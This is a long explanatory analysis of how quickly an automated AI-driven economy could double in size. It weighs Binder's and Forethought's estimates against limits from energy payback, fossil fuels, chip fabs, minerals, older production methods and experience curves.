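| **Fastest growth of the whole economy** | 1.15 a year (doubling in 7 months) | 0.48 a year (doubling in 1.4 years) |

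These figures are for emergency utilisation. They leave out capital that exists only to serve human workers, which is why growth is faster than the 0.79 a year in Binder's first estimate.

With today's energy mix, no single sector holds the economy back. Oil and gas have the longest payback time, and even they would allow growth of 9 a year on their own. The whole economy grows much more slowly because every sector also needs the products of the others. In the earlier two-industry example, the payback times of one year for machines and eight months for energy add up to 1.67 years, which gives a growth rate of 0.60. Because the delay is spread across so many sectors, removing one sector's share raises growth only moderately. If energy were free, Binder's growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5.

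If all electricity came from solar, the power sector would hold the others back most. Its payback time of 1.57 years would limit growth to 0.64 a year even if expanding the other sectors took no resources, and including those sectors lowers the limit only to 0.48. The payback time is long because solar panels take a lot of energy to make, and because electricity would also have to replace the coal, oil and gas now used to make them. The estimate is for today's panels, which manufacturers design to last 25 years. Panels designed for fast reproduction could take far less energy to make.

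### Oil and the cost of electrification

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run truly short. Producers had extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels by the end of 2024, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Roughly a third of past production went into building today's capital. Building that much again would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during construction.

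Binder is inconsistent about how much the economy could grow on the remaining oil. In the main text he expects an economy four times today's size to exhaust most of it, but in an appendix he puts the limit at about double. His numbers imply a limit in between, since 1.5 trillion barrels would be enough for one and a half to two more copies of today's capital. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in about 18 months.

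Natural gas and coal would last longer than oil. People have used about half of all recoverable oil, but only 16% of the gas and about 4% of the coal. Gas could support an economy eight to ten times the size of today's. One reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, and Binder replied that his oil limit applies only to today's production methods. A shortage of oil would therefore raise costs without capping growth. If oil and gas needed five times as much capital per unit, growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. If they needed ten times as much, it would fall to 0.41.

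Burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate, so an economy might have to electrify long before fossil fuels ran out. To estimate the effect, *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes fossil fuels from every industry's purchases and replaces every three units of fuel energy with one unit of electricity, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raises electricity demand by 42%. The table gives annual growth rates at emergency utilisation, excluding construction delays, with doubling times in brackets. Each row is for a grid that relies on a single technology.

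| Energy source | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, today's costs | 0.79 (0.9 years) | – |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.68 (1.0 years) |
| Wind | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.65 (1.1 years) |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 (1.2 years) | – |
| Nuclear | 0.48 (1.4 years) | 0.50 (1.4 years) |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 (1.9 years) | 0.45 (1.5 years) |

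Solar without storage doesn't fit the rest of the calculation, although it looks cheap, because factories that stopped at sunset would lose much of the benefit of the longer hours assumed under emergency utilisation. Even four hours of batteries would not keep them running until morning. When a reader raised this, Binder agreed that four hours is not enough and that batteries can be expensive. Real grids would combine several sources, which should reduce the need for storage.

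Construction delays similar to those in Binder's headline estimate would lengthen the doubling time for solar with batteries to about 1.7 years at 2030 costs, or 2.1 years at 2023 costs. This agrees with Binder's more recent statement that doubling times in an electrified economy would be closer to two years than one.

The headline doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years is therefore too short for an economy without fossil fuels. That range accounts for more expensive energy and ores by doubling the capital that mining, oil and gas need, which lowers growth at emergency utilisation by about 0.09 a year. Switching to solar with batteries lowers the same growth rate by 0.34 a year, even at 2030 costs.

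Binder's two solar calculations are also hard to reconcile. Solar without storage reduces growth by less than a quarter in the table above, but by more than half in the payback calculation. This is only partly because the economy in the payback calculation starts out growing faster, so a slow power sector reduces its growth by a larger proportion. The payback result is closer to the earlier result for solar with batteries, which is the more realistic of the two cases.

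Electrification would also put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals kept burning fossil fuels. Even with very expensive oil and gas, a country burning them would grow at 0.58 a year, compared with 0.45 for one using solar and batteries. If two countries started equal and grew at those rates, the one burning fossil fuels would be almost twice as large as the other after five years.

### Chips

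Chips are the strongest candidate for a hard cap on growth. A LessWrong reader who raised this possibility with Binder still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, and thought chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of capital even under pessimistic assumptions about their cost.

He is right that the share is small. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, even after a boom that doubled it. But this only helps if chipmakers can expand when someone pays them to.

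In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, or fab, doubts that fabs can expand quickly. The engineer estimates that a leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Engineers then usually need another one to two years to reduce the share of defective chips, because they have to run real wafers through thousands of steps, and each run can take months. A fab started on the day capable robots arrived might take three to six years to reach full output.

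The tools are an even tighter constraint. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the smallest features on chips. Each machine costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tons and arrives 12–18 months after the order. The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another. The yearly figure is far more plausible, since 65 a quarter would bring in $78 billion a year, well above ASML's total annual sales. Doubling output every year for four years would take ASML from 65 machines a year to more than 1,000, and its suppliers of mirrors and lasers would have to keep up.

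The industry association SEMI expects leading-edge capacity to grow 14% a year, which doubles it in a little over five years. The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots and AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would together raise growth only to about 17–18% a year, doubling capacity in four to four and a half years. Fabs are already highly automated, so robots inside them would add little.

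That forecast is too pessimistic for a fully automated economy. The engineer calls it a guess and applies it only to the first two or three years. The engineer also considers robots mainly as technicians inside fabs, although they would help more by building new plants for ASML's suppliers. Today's 14% partly reflects how much capacity investors want. Polysilicon makers doubled their capacity every 1.4 years once prices justified it, but their plants are much simpler than an EUV machine and many companies can build them. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, though even that would mean doubling only about every 15 months.

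How soon a cap would matter depends on how much of the chip supply the automated economy needs at the start. Suppose its needs double every year while supply grows 14% a year. If it starts out using 10% of the supply, it will need the entire supply after about four years, which fits the reader's guess about the fourth doubling. If it starts at 1%, reaching that point takes about eight years. Chipmakers could expand a great deal in that time, especially if they saw the shortage coming.

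High-bandwidth memory feeds data to AI processors, and Epoch AI estimates that the supply shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on frontier models. If each robot needed one such agent, even the low estimate could cover the 20 million robots in year four of Binder's transition model, though AI office workers would compete for the same memory. The hundreds of millions of robots in year eight would need more memory or more efficient models. The memory shipped through 2027 could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so how well small models can control robots may matter more than how fast companies can build chip factories.

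Software improvements could also substitute for chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If each robot's computing needs only halved every year, the number of robots could double every year with the same number of chips. But the five benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover mathematics, science and games, and progress in controlling robots could be slower. Binder's growth rates assume fixed technology, so they exclude such improvements.

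Manufacturers could also turn to older chip designs. Another reader on LessWrong suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to scale up quickly, but that production of chips with larger features would be much easier to expand. Such chips do less work for the same money and electricity. If they made computing five times as expensive, Binder's results imply that the doubling time would rise by at most about five months. So a shortage of leading-edge chips is likely to slow the first few doublings, but unlikely to limit the whole economy's growth to 14% a year for long.

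### Minerals

As ores get poorer, miners have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. Mines for iron, the most important metal in a fast-growing economy, would need at most about one and a half times as much. Together these increases would lower growth by about 0.02 a year, adding roughly a week to the doubling time. The long wait for new mines is a separate problem.

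Copper is the bulk metal most likely to run short. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining as much again. Typical ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today. It would contain about 0.15% once capital had grown tenfold. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Tenfold growth would also require about 7 billion more tonnes of copper, while estimates of total resources are 5–6 billion. Copper would therefore slow growth only slightly for about three doublings, but by more after that unless builders use less of it.

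Aluminium could replace much of the copper. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. Some rarer elements are harder to replace. The rare-earth element dysprosium helps magnets withstand heat, and ferrite magnets, which need no rare earths, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets.

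### Would cheap labour make everything else scarce?

The critic of Forethought's analysis who raised the problem of mine lead times also made a more general objection. Production needs land, energy and raw materials as well as labour, so if robots made labour abundant and cheap, these other inputs would become scarce and much more expensive, and growth would slow. The critic noted that labour was the cheap and abundant input in Europe for most of the last thousand years, so a return to that situation would not be extraordinary.

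How much this would slow growth depends on how easily producers can substitute one input for another. Suppose land and other natural resources earn 5% of income and keep that share as they become scarcer. Doubling everything else then raises output by 93% instead of 100%. After ten doublings of capital, each machine would produce about 30% less than today, so capital would take about 40% longer to double. That is a fairly small slowdown after a thousandfold expansion. If substitution is harder than that, natural resources take a rising share of income as they become scarcer, and growth eventually stops.

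One of Davidson's two replies was that Forethought's estimate already includes the cost of resources, because it measures how much value capital adds, and capital can be used for mining as well as manufacturing. This is a better defence of Binder's tables than of Forethought's own calculation, which uses only manufacturing's output and capital.

Davidson also replied that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found new deposits, used materials more efficiently or switched to substitutes. For the past few hundred years, societies have spent only a minority of their income on raw materials, which suggests that supply wasn't a serious constraint. Robots would also provide more labour and machinery for mining. He therefore thought that sceptics should explain why a shortage would stop growth now when it never has before.

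Another participant replied that GDP is still growing, so nothing has ever put a hard cap on it, and the same argument would dismiss any possible limit. The amount of past growth there is to learn from also matters. The participant estimated that the world economy has grown by four to five factors of ten in the last 10,000 years, with a bit more than half of those factors coming since the Industrial Revolution. On that record, a resource bottleneck during the next factor of ten would be surprising. One during the next three would be less likely than not, but not very surprising.

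A simple rule gives similar odds. If growth has continued through n factors of ten and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it stops within the next k is roughly k/(n + k). With n = 4.5, that is 18% for the next factor of ten and 40% for the next three. Counting only growth since the Industrial Revolution, with n = 2.5, gives 29% and 55%. These odds ignore everything known about particular resources, so they can't replace estimates of how much oil or copper is left. But they show that history supports Davidson much better for the first few doublings than for later ones. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, in a decade.

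## Does the energy needed to build power plants limit growth?

Today's solar panels would limit growth. In a reasonably sunny place, a panel takes about six months to two years to produce the energy used to make it, so an economy powered by such panels could not double much faster than once a year. But manufacturers design these panels to last for decades. Binder estimates that a much flimsier solar system, built to last one year, could produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. The energy supply could then double in ten days to a month.

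### Why payback time limits growth

The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. As with any payback time P, the fastest possible growth rate is 1/P. Cheaper robots or faster factories can't raise this limit, because the energy to build new systems still has to be produced.

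An economy also needs energy for other things. If a share φ of its energy goes into building more power supply, then

g = φ / P.

If the payback time is one year and a quarter of all energy goes into building new power supply, the growth rate g is 0.25 a year and the doubling time is 2.8 years. Binder's all-solar economy has a payback time of 1.57 years and grows at 0.48 a year, so it would put about three-quarters of its electricity into expanding the electricity supply.

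### The objection to Forethought's estimate

A reader of Forethought's analysis argued that energy payback times set a hard limit on how fast factories can copy themselves. The reader cited a meta-analysis that found payback times of 1 to 4 years for solar panels, depending on the technology, and a study that found a payback time of about half a year for a wind turbine in north-eastern Brazil. A solar-powered factory would therefore need at least a year to copy itself, and a wind-powered one at least half a year. Neither figure includes storage, which aluminium smelters and chip factories would need because they can't tolerate long shutdowns. After allowing for storage and the energy needed to build the factory, the reader expected replication to take years.

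The limit is slightly looser than the reader supposed, because with continuous reinvestment the doubling time is only 0.69 of the payback time.

Recent studies also find shorter energy payback times for solar. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) estimates 0.5 to 1.2 years for large American solar farms, including the energy needed to install, maintain and dispose of them. The same Chinese-made module would have a payback time of 0.44 years on an Indian roof and 1.42 years on a Canadian one, according to *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021). *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about one year, depending on location, and attributes the improvement to using less silicon per watt.

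These figures are too favorable for an economy without fossil fuels because of how analysts count energy. Primary energy is energy as it comes from nature, such as the heat in coal. Power stations in Kansas turn about 32% of it into electricity, so Smith and colleagues credit each kilowatt-hour from a solar farm there with saving about three kilowatt-hours of primary energy. This credit makes sense when solar power replaces coal and gas, but not in an all-solar economy, which would burn no fuel.

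The last column of the table removes this credit. It divides the published payback time by the efficiency of the local grid.

| Location of solar farm | Published payback time | Payback time counting only delivered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Fredonia, Kansas | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Seattle, Washington | 1.2 years | 3.4 years |

The last column is too pessimistic because it still counts the energy used to make the panels as primary energy. IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021) warn against comparing fuels directly with electricity. Much of the energy used to make a panel is electricity, and factories running on solar power would avoid losing two-thirds of the fuel's energy in power stations. If all the energy used were electricity from a grid as inefficient as the one in Kansas, the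 two corrections would cancel out, and the payback time would again be 0.6 years. The true figure for Kansas is between 0.6 and 1.9 years, a range that includes Binder's 1.57 years, and depends on how much electricity it takes to replace the fuel that manufacturers now burn for heat.

The objection is therefore roughly right about today's solar panels, even though it is based on payback times that are mostly too long. If panels had a payback time of one year, an economy that doubled every year would have to put 69% of its energy into new ones.

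### A solar system built to last one year

Another reader replied that no physical law requires an energy payback time of a year, since plants such as duckweed double in days. Binder has since worked out a detailed design. He argues that most of a panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. A fleet that doubles every few months doesn't need that durability, because year-old panels supply only a small part of its power.

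His panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, generate the electricity. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Each is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use. The perovskite accounts for about 7% of the energy needed to make the panel. Nearly half goes into the plastic sheets, and most of the rest into a barrier against moisture.

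The panel takes 4.08 MJ per square metre to make. Binder assumes that it converts 25% of sunlight into electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring. At a sunny site, where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, it delivers 40 watts. Its payback time is therefore

4,080,000 J / 40 W = 102,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. *Solar cells with one-day energy payback for the factories of the future*, published in 2012, also aimed for a one-day payback, using a technology that needs little heat and no very scarce elements.

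Most of the energy needed to build the complete system goes into the equipment that moves electricity. Copper cables collect the current, converters raise its voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to factories. Binder chose aluminium because it conducts well for the energy it takes to make.

For power at night, he uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the electricity they take in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. But obtaining iron ore takes almost no energy, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

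| Distance from panels to factories | Payback time without storage | Payback time with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km | 12 days | 10 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

When power is sent over long distances, storage shortens the time the system takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Without storage, the lines have to carry the whole midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor as carrying the same average power as a steady current.

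These figures use the energy that today's industrial processes need. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning raw materials into finished ones. If every process reached that minimum, the 1,000 km system with storage would generate the energy needed to build it in about three days. Real processes won't reach the minimum, but the best iron and aluminium producers already use no more than about twice as much.

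Binder's ten-day figure also uses the stricter of the two accounting conventions, counting inputs mostly as primary energy and output as delivered electricity. The comparable figure for today's solar farm in Kansas is 1.9 years, without storage or long transmission lines. His system would therefore recover the energy used to build it at least 60 times faster.

### Delays and young factories

An energy payback time of ten days would allow solar panels to double in number in as little as a week if they took no time to make and their factories took no energy to build. Accounting for manufacturing time and the energy used to build factories raises the minimum doubling time to roughly two weeks.

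Binder estimates an average delay of 2.4 days between using energy to build a solar power system and getting power from it. Smelting aluminium takes about a day, and new panels can't generate power until the sun is up. Refining copper takes a week, but it uses so little of the total energy that it barely affects the average.

The energy used to build factories matters more because, as with the factory cost of a robot, fast growth leaves less output to spread it over. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell that takes about 2.6 terajoules (TJ) to build. Making aluminium in the cell takes 62 TJ a year, so the cell uses as much energy in 16 days as it took to build. Over 20 years of operation, the energy used to build the cell would add very little to the total. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average age of a machine is 1/g. If the economy doubles every 13 days, the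 average age is only 19 days, and building the cells adds more than 80% to the energy needed to make aluminium.

Faster growth thus lengthens the payback time, because the factories are younger. Binder writes this as

P = P₀ + Qg,

where P₀ is the payback time if factories took no energy to build, and Q measures how much energy the factories need. For the 1,000 km system with storage, P₀ is 10.4 days and Q is 154 days². The fastest possible growth rate is 1/P, so

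10.4g + 154g² = 1,

which gives g = 0.054 a day. The payback time is then almost 19 days, of which the factories account for about eight.

| What the calculation includes | Fastest growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the power system | 35 | 7 days |
| Also delays in making it | 29 | 9 days |
| Also energy to build the factories, but no delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Factories and all delays | 16 | 16 days |

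For Binder's other designs, with panels next to the factories or with no storage, the doubling time is between 9 and 23 days. Transport lengthens this because materials may wait at each step of the supply chain. Binder finds that even with waits of up to 12 days per step, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Nobody has built this system. Binder developed the design with Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, and had its successor estimate the size and construction time of the 36 kinds of plant that would make it. He says readers shouldn't take the precise numbers too seriously, but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread across many components. That limits the effect of an error in any one component, but not of an error common to all the plants, which could arise because that successor sized each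 plant as the lightest that could do the job.

Binder checks this by assuming that the plants need as much capital as today's industries do, which raises the doubling time from 13 days to 32. The assumed construction times also look optimistic, at two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for the hottest. If the delay is instead six months, as it is for structures in his headline estimate, his formula gives a doubling time of about six weeks. With both today's capital needs and the six-month delay, it is roughly ten weeks. Whether energy allows doubling times of weeks therefore depends on very fast construction, but energy would not rule out annual doubling even if construction were slow.

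The calculation also assumes that the power system can use all the energy it produces. If the rest of the economy used 90% of that energy, the minimum doubling time would rise from 13 days to about 12 weeks, not counting any delays. The effect would be the same if all the energy requirements were ten times higher than estimated. If both were true, the doubling time would be about two years.

The panels' durability is a bigger concern than their assumed efficiency. The reader who raised the original objection agreed that payback times could fall a lot, but expected fragility to set the limit, since a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless. Philipps and Warmuth report that commercial silicon modules have reached just under 25% efficiency and that perovskite cells have reached 26.9% in the laboratory. It is less certain that a thin perovskite film would keep working outdoors for a year,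 or that the battery would last, since researchers have tested its catalyst for only hundreds of hours.

The result would still hold if the panels and batteries wore out sooner. In an economy that doubled every year, building and replacing them would take about 4% of all energy if they lasted one year and about 12% if they lasted only three months, still far below the 69% for today's panels with a one-year payback. But more frequent replacement would take much more robot labour, and a storm that destroyed the film across a whole region could cut off that region's power.

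Binder's figures for storage imply about 12 hours of battery capacity, enough for a night but not for a week of cloudy weather. Storing a week's supply would raise the payback time from 10 days to about 35. Long transmission lines from sunnier regions could reduce the need for so much storage, but building them also takes energy.

Materials and land would eventually limit growth more than energy payback would. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW). Binder estimates that known reserves of caesium and iodine, which both go into the perovskite, would run out at around 60–70 TW, less than two doublings from today's rate. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder expects caesium-free designs to be possible. Tin would run short at several hundred terawatts. A system that lasts only a year would also have to recycle these elements almost completely,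 or producers would have to mine the same quantity again every year. The film also contains lead, so damaged or abandoned panels could pollute the ground.

Covering all the world's land with these panels would produce about 6,000 TW, a level today's supply would reach after between eight and nine doublings. At one doubling every 16 days, that would take less than five months, so doubling times of weeks could not last long on Earth. An economy that doubled every year could grow for more than eight years before reaching the same limit.

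All of this concerns only the power sector. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He thinks they could plausibly take longer to double than the power supply, and he finds their limits harder to estimate from physics.

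## How short could doubling times become with better methods and technology?

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that production methods factories already use, or once used, could cut the fastest doubling time from about a year to four to eight months. Doubling times could fall further as producers learned from experience, perhaps to several weeks, but nobody has measured how fast production would improve this way across a whole automated economy. The case for doubling times of days rests on comparisons with insects and on machines that nobody has built.

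### Better use of known methods

Binder's first estimate assumes that robots do human jobs in plants that otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Part 3 also considers changes to the plants, but only those that need no new technology. It starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes that plants run at emergency utilisation and builders match the fastest construction on record.

The best-supported saving comes from cutting what businesses need only because they employ people. An automated mining company doesn't need an office block, a payroll department or lunch for its crews. Binder removes such items entirely. He also takes 10% off the cost of things robots would still need but in a simpler form, such as lorries without cabs and factories without locker rooms. Most of the saved capital is office and commercial buildings. These cuts alone raise growth to 0.88 a year, shortening the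 doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. Some services are hard to classify, since a company run by AI would still need audits and some legal advice, and Binder's split for these is a crude estimate.

Running every plant as well as the best ones helps much less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile gets 40–50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory. Binder cites Bloom and colleagues, who attribute about a third of such gaps to management, research, information technology and workers' education, all of which AI could supply. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by about 12%. Binder assumes half of this gain comes from using less labour, which hardly matters once labour is cheap. The capital and materials needed per unit of output would therefore fall by only about 6%.

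That is far less than the two- to fourfold gain from AI management that cuts Forethought's main estimate from two years to one. AI might run factories better than any human manager, but the differences between existing plants don't support so large a gain.

Cheaper, less durable equipment could matter more. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and a flimsier version would cost $90,000. At a real interest rate of 5%, the flimsier version saves $500 a year in interest. If companies have already chosen the best design for today's conditions, its extra wear must also cost about $500 a year, or they would have switched. In an economy growing at 0.88 a year, the interest rate would be about 88%, so switching would save $8,800 a year in interest, while the extra wear would still cost around $500.

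Physical requirements limit how far this can go, because foundations have to carry their load and power lines their current. In Binder's upper estimate, every type of capital reaches its engineering limit, and growth rises from 0.68 to almost 0.85 a year. About half of the gain comes from buildings and other structures. But these engineering limits are guesses by Claude, an AI model, and aren't based on measurements.

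Finally, cheap robots would make it worthwhile to use more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. In his model, half of all industries then use less than half as much equipment per unit of output. This is the least certain of the four changes, because Binder extrapolates from studies of how companies respond to small wage changes to predict their response to a 92% fall.

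### Why methods from 1947 would allow faster growth

Old production records provide a separate check on the effect of cheap labour. Binder calculates that, if labour were free, American production methods from 1947 would allow growth more than twice as fast as methods from 2017. Over those 70 years, American industry came to produce far more per worker by giving each worker more machinery, and an economy of machines grows more slowly if it needs more machinery for the same output.

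Binder compares an old steel mill that employs 50 workers with a modern one that employs five. To see why companies switched, suppose the old mill needs $1 million of equipment and the modern one needs $5 million for the same output. Each worker costs $70,000 a year. Interest and wear cost 10% of the equipment's value per year today and 100% in the fast-growing economy.

| Yearly cost of labour and equipment | Old mill | Modern mill |
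|---|---|---|
| Today | $3.6 million | $0.85 million |
| Automated economy, with labour at 8% of today's wage | $1.28 million | $5.03 million |

The modern mill is much cheaper today, but the old one would be much cheaper in a fast-growing automated economy.

An automated economy couldn't use only 1947 methods, because nobody made robots or modern computers then. Binder therefore lets it choose the best method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Of 398 industries, he finds 97 whose products are similar enough to compare across at least some of those years. Choosing a year means accepting all of that year's inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter requires 1972 construction methods and 1972 law firms. The model takes most heavy industrial materials from the oldest tables and most machinery from 1987.

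| Methods available | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Best method from any year for the most comparable goods, without human needs | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Best method from any year for all 97 industries, without human needs, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

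The 7.4-month figure is the most credible of the results that use old methods. It is based on comparing goods in physical units, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours, and adds only the saving Binder trusts most. The fastest results also rely on comparing machinery by its inflation-adjusted price, which is a poor guide to whether a machine from 1987 could do the work of one from 2017. The 1947 capital data are also partly reconstructed, because Binder fills gaps in them with the 1963 mix of assets.

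Some of the old advantage may also be impossible to recover, because mines and wells needed less equipment when deposits were richer. Binder hasn't recalculated the effect of depletion for the new mix of methods, but he doubts that it would change the overall conclusion.

His central range of 1 to 2 a year also depends on fossil fuels. If today's solar panels supplied all the electricity, the power sector alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. Reaching even the bottom of the range without fossil fuels would require much better panels, such as the short-lived ones Binder has designed. The range also assumes that owners reinvest everything and that builders face no regulatory delays.

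### Learning by building

These figures all assume that technology stays the same. Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumber human ones. Forethought estimates the effect of better technology from experience curves. If robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

The estimate depends on how many times production must double before costs halve. The figures Forethought collects from other industries range from 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the whole economy is about 3. Computer chips are an extreme outlier at 0.2. Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Solar panel prices fall 26% with each doubling of production, so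 they halve after 2.3 doublings, which is within this range.

If costs halve after n doublings and the first doubling takes 12 months, then doubling number k takes

12 × 2^(−(k − 1)/n) months.

| Doublings needed to halve costs (n) | 1st doubling | 4th | 7th | 10th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.5 months | 6 days | 17 hours | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
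| 5 | 12 months | 7.9 months | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| No learning | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |

Within Forethought's range, the tenth doubling could take anywhere from less than a day to more than three months. The total time varies less, because the early doublings take up most of it in every case.

The formula can't hold forever, because with n = 3 it implies infinitely many doublings within five years. It also ignores construction lags. If an economy that doubles once a year with a six-month lag became eight times as productive but construction got no faster, its doubling time would fall to three and a half months rather than a month and a half.

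Experience curves from today's industries are also an imperfect guide because they track the whole cost of a product, including wages. An automated economy would already have cut its labour costs to a fraction of today's, so only savings in equipment, materials, energy and time could make it grow faster. American industry gained 70 years of experience after 1947, yet the rate at which it could have grown with free labour more than halved, because companies were trying to save labour. If labour were cheap, they would have strong reasons to save capital instead. Solar manufacturers have saved capital to some extent, since their output grew faster than their spending on equipment, but no whole economy has done so at the speed Forethought's range implies.

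### How far could learning go before growth ran out of room?

Forethought extrapolates its curves to the largest number of robots that Earth could support. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when it did the calculation. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts, there could be 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many. In Forethought's middle case, the doubling time falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase in production and reaches a few hours at that limit. In the cautious case, it reaches a few days. In the most optimistic case, it falls below a second, which is absurd for a physical machine and shows how far the calculation extrapolates beyond the data.

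Robots could multiply a billionfold only because there are so few of them now, whereas the world already has many power plants, mines and factories. The same 5% of sunlight is about 550 times the energy the world uses today, so if energy use grew in step with physical capital, the economy could double only about nine times. By the table above, its doubling time would then be about six weeks with n = 3, or a little over three months with n = 5. Forethought acknowledges that it left out other kinds of capital, and that any kind with a slower experience curve could hold back the rest. For physical capital as a whole, this evidence therefore supports a doubling time of weeks to months better than one of hours.

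### Would a superintelligence learn faster?

A reader of Forethought's analysis argued that these curves describe human learning, and that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve costs because it would learn more from each experiment. Davidson replied that this would give only a one-time speedup. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, it would reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but costs would then fall at the same rate per doubling as before.

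Suppose costs halve every three doublings. A one-off tenfold gain in learning would then divide every doubling time in the table by 2.2, so ten doublings would take 2.0 years instead of 4.4. If the superintelligence instead steepened the curve, so that costs halved every one and a half doublings, ten doublings would take 2.7 years. The choice between these assumptions therefore changes the time for the first ten doublings by only 0.7 years. It matters more later, because the tenth doubling would take three weeks with the one-off gain and six days with the steeper curve.

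Davidson argued against a steeper curve because it would require the superintelligence's advantage to keep increasing. If the superintelligence began by learning ten times as much per robot as people do, it might eventually have to learn more than a thousand times as much, and he saw no reason for that. The reader answered that such ratios do occur. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works the first time, whereas people without physics or precise measurements might have needed a thousand failures. Firewood probably cost about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, however much people gathered, until machines took over logging.

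Davidson thought these examples showed human learning reaching a plateau that a superintelligence might pass, which is different from a steeper curve. But he accepted that a superintelligence might discover better research methods, as people did with the scientific method, and that the gains could look like a steeper curve if they arrived gradually.

There is no direct evidence on either side, since nobody has observed a superintelligence running a factory. The reader predicted that experience curves would differ between car companies, which researchers could check. Davidson also expected such differences, but thought they would disappear over a long enough run of production. Forethought's one-year starting point already includes a large gain from AI management, so adding another one-off gain for faster learning could double-count some of that advantage.

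### What living things suggest

Organisms are the only machines known to copy themselves from raw materials without help. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to build an industrial economy. It looks instead at animals with brains, which might be able to follow instructions or carry out complex behaviour. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought infers that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman had already argued that a doubling time of a few months could be a conservative estimate for a machine economy, because some complex organisms copy themselves in days.

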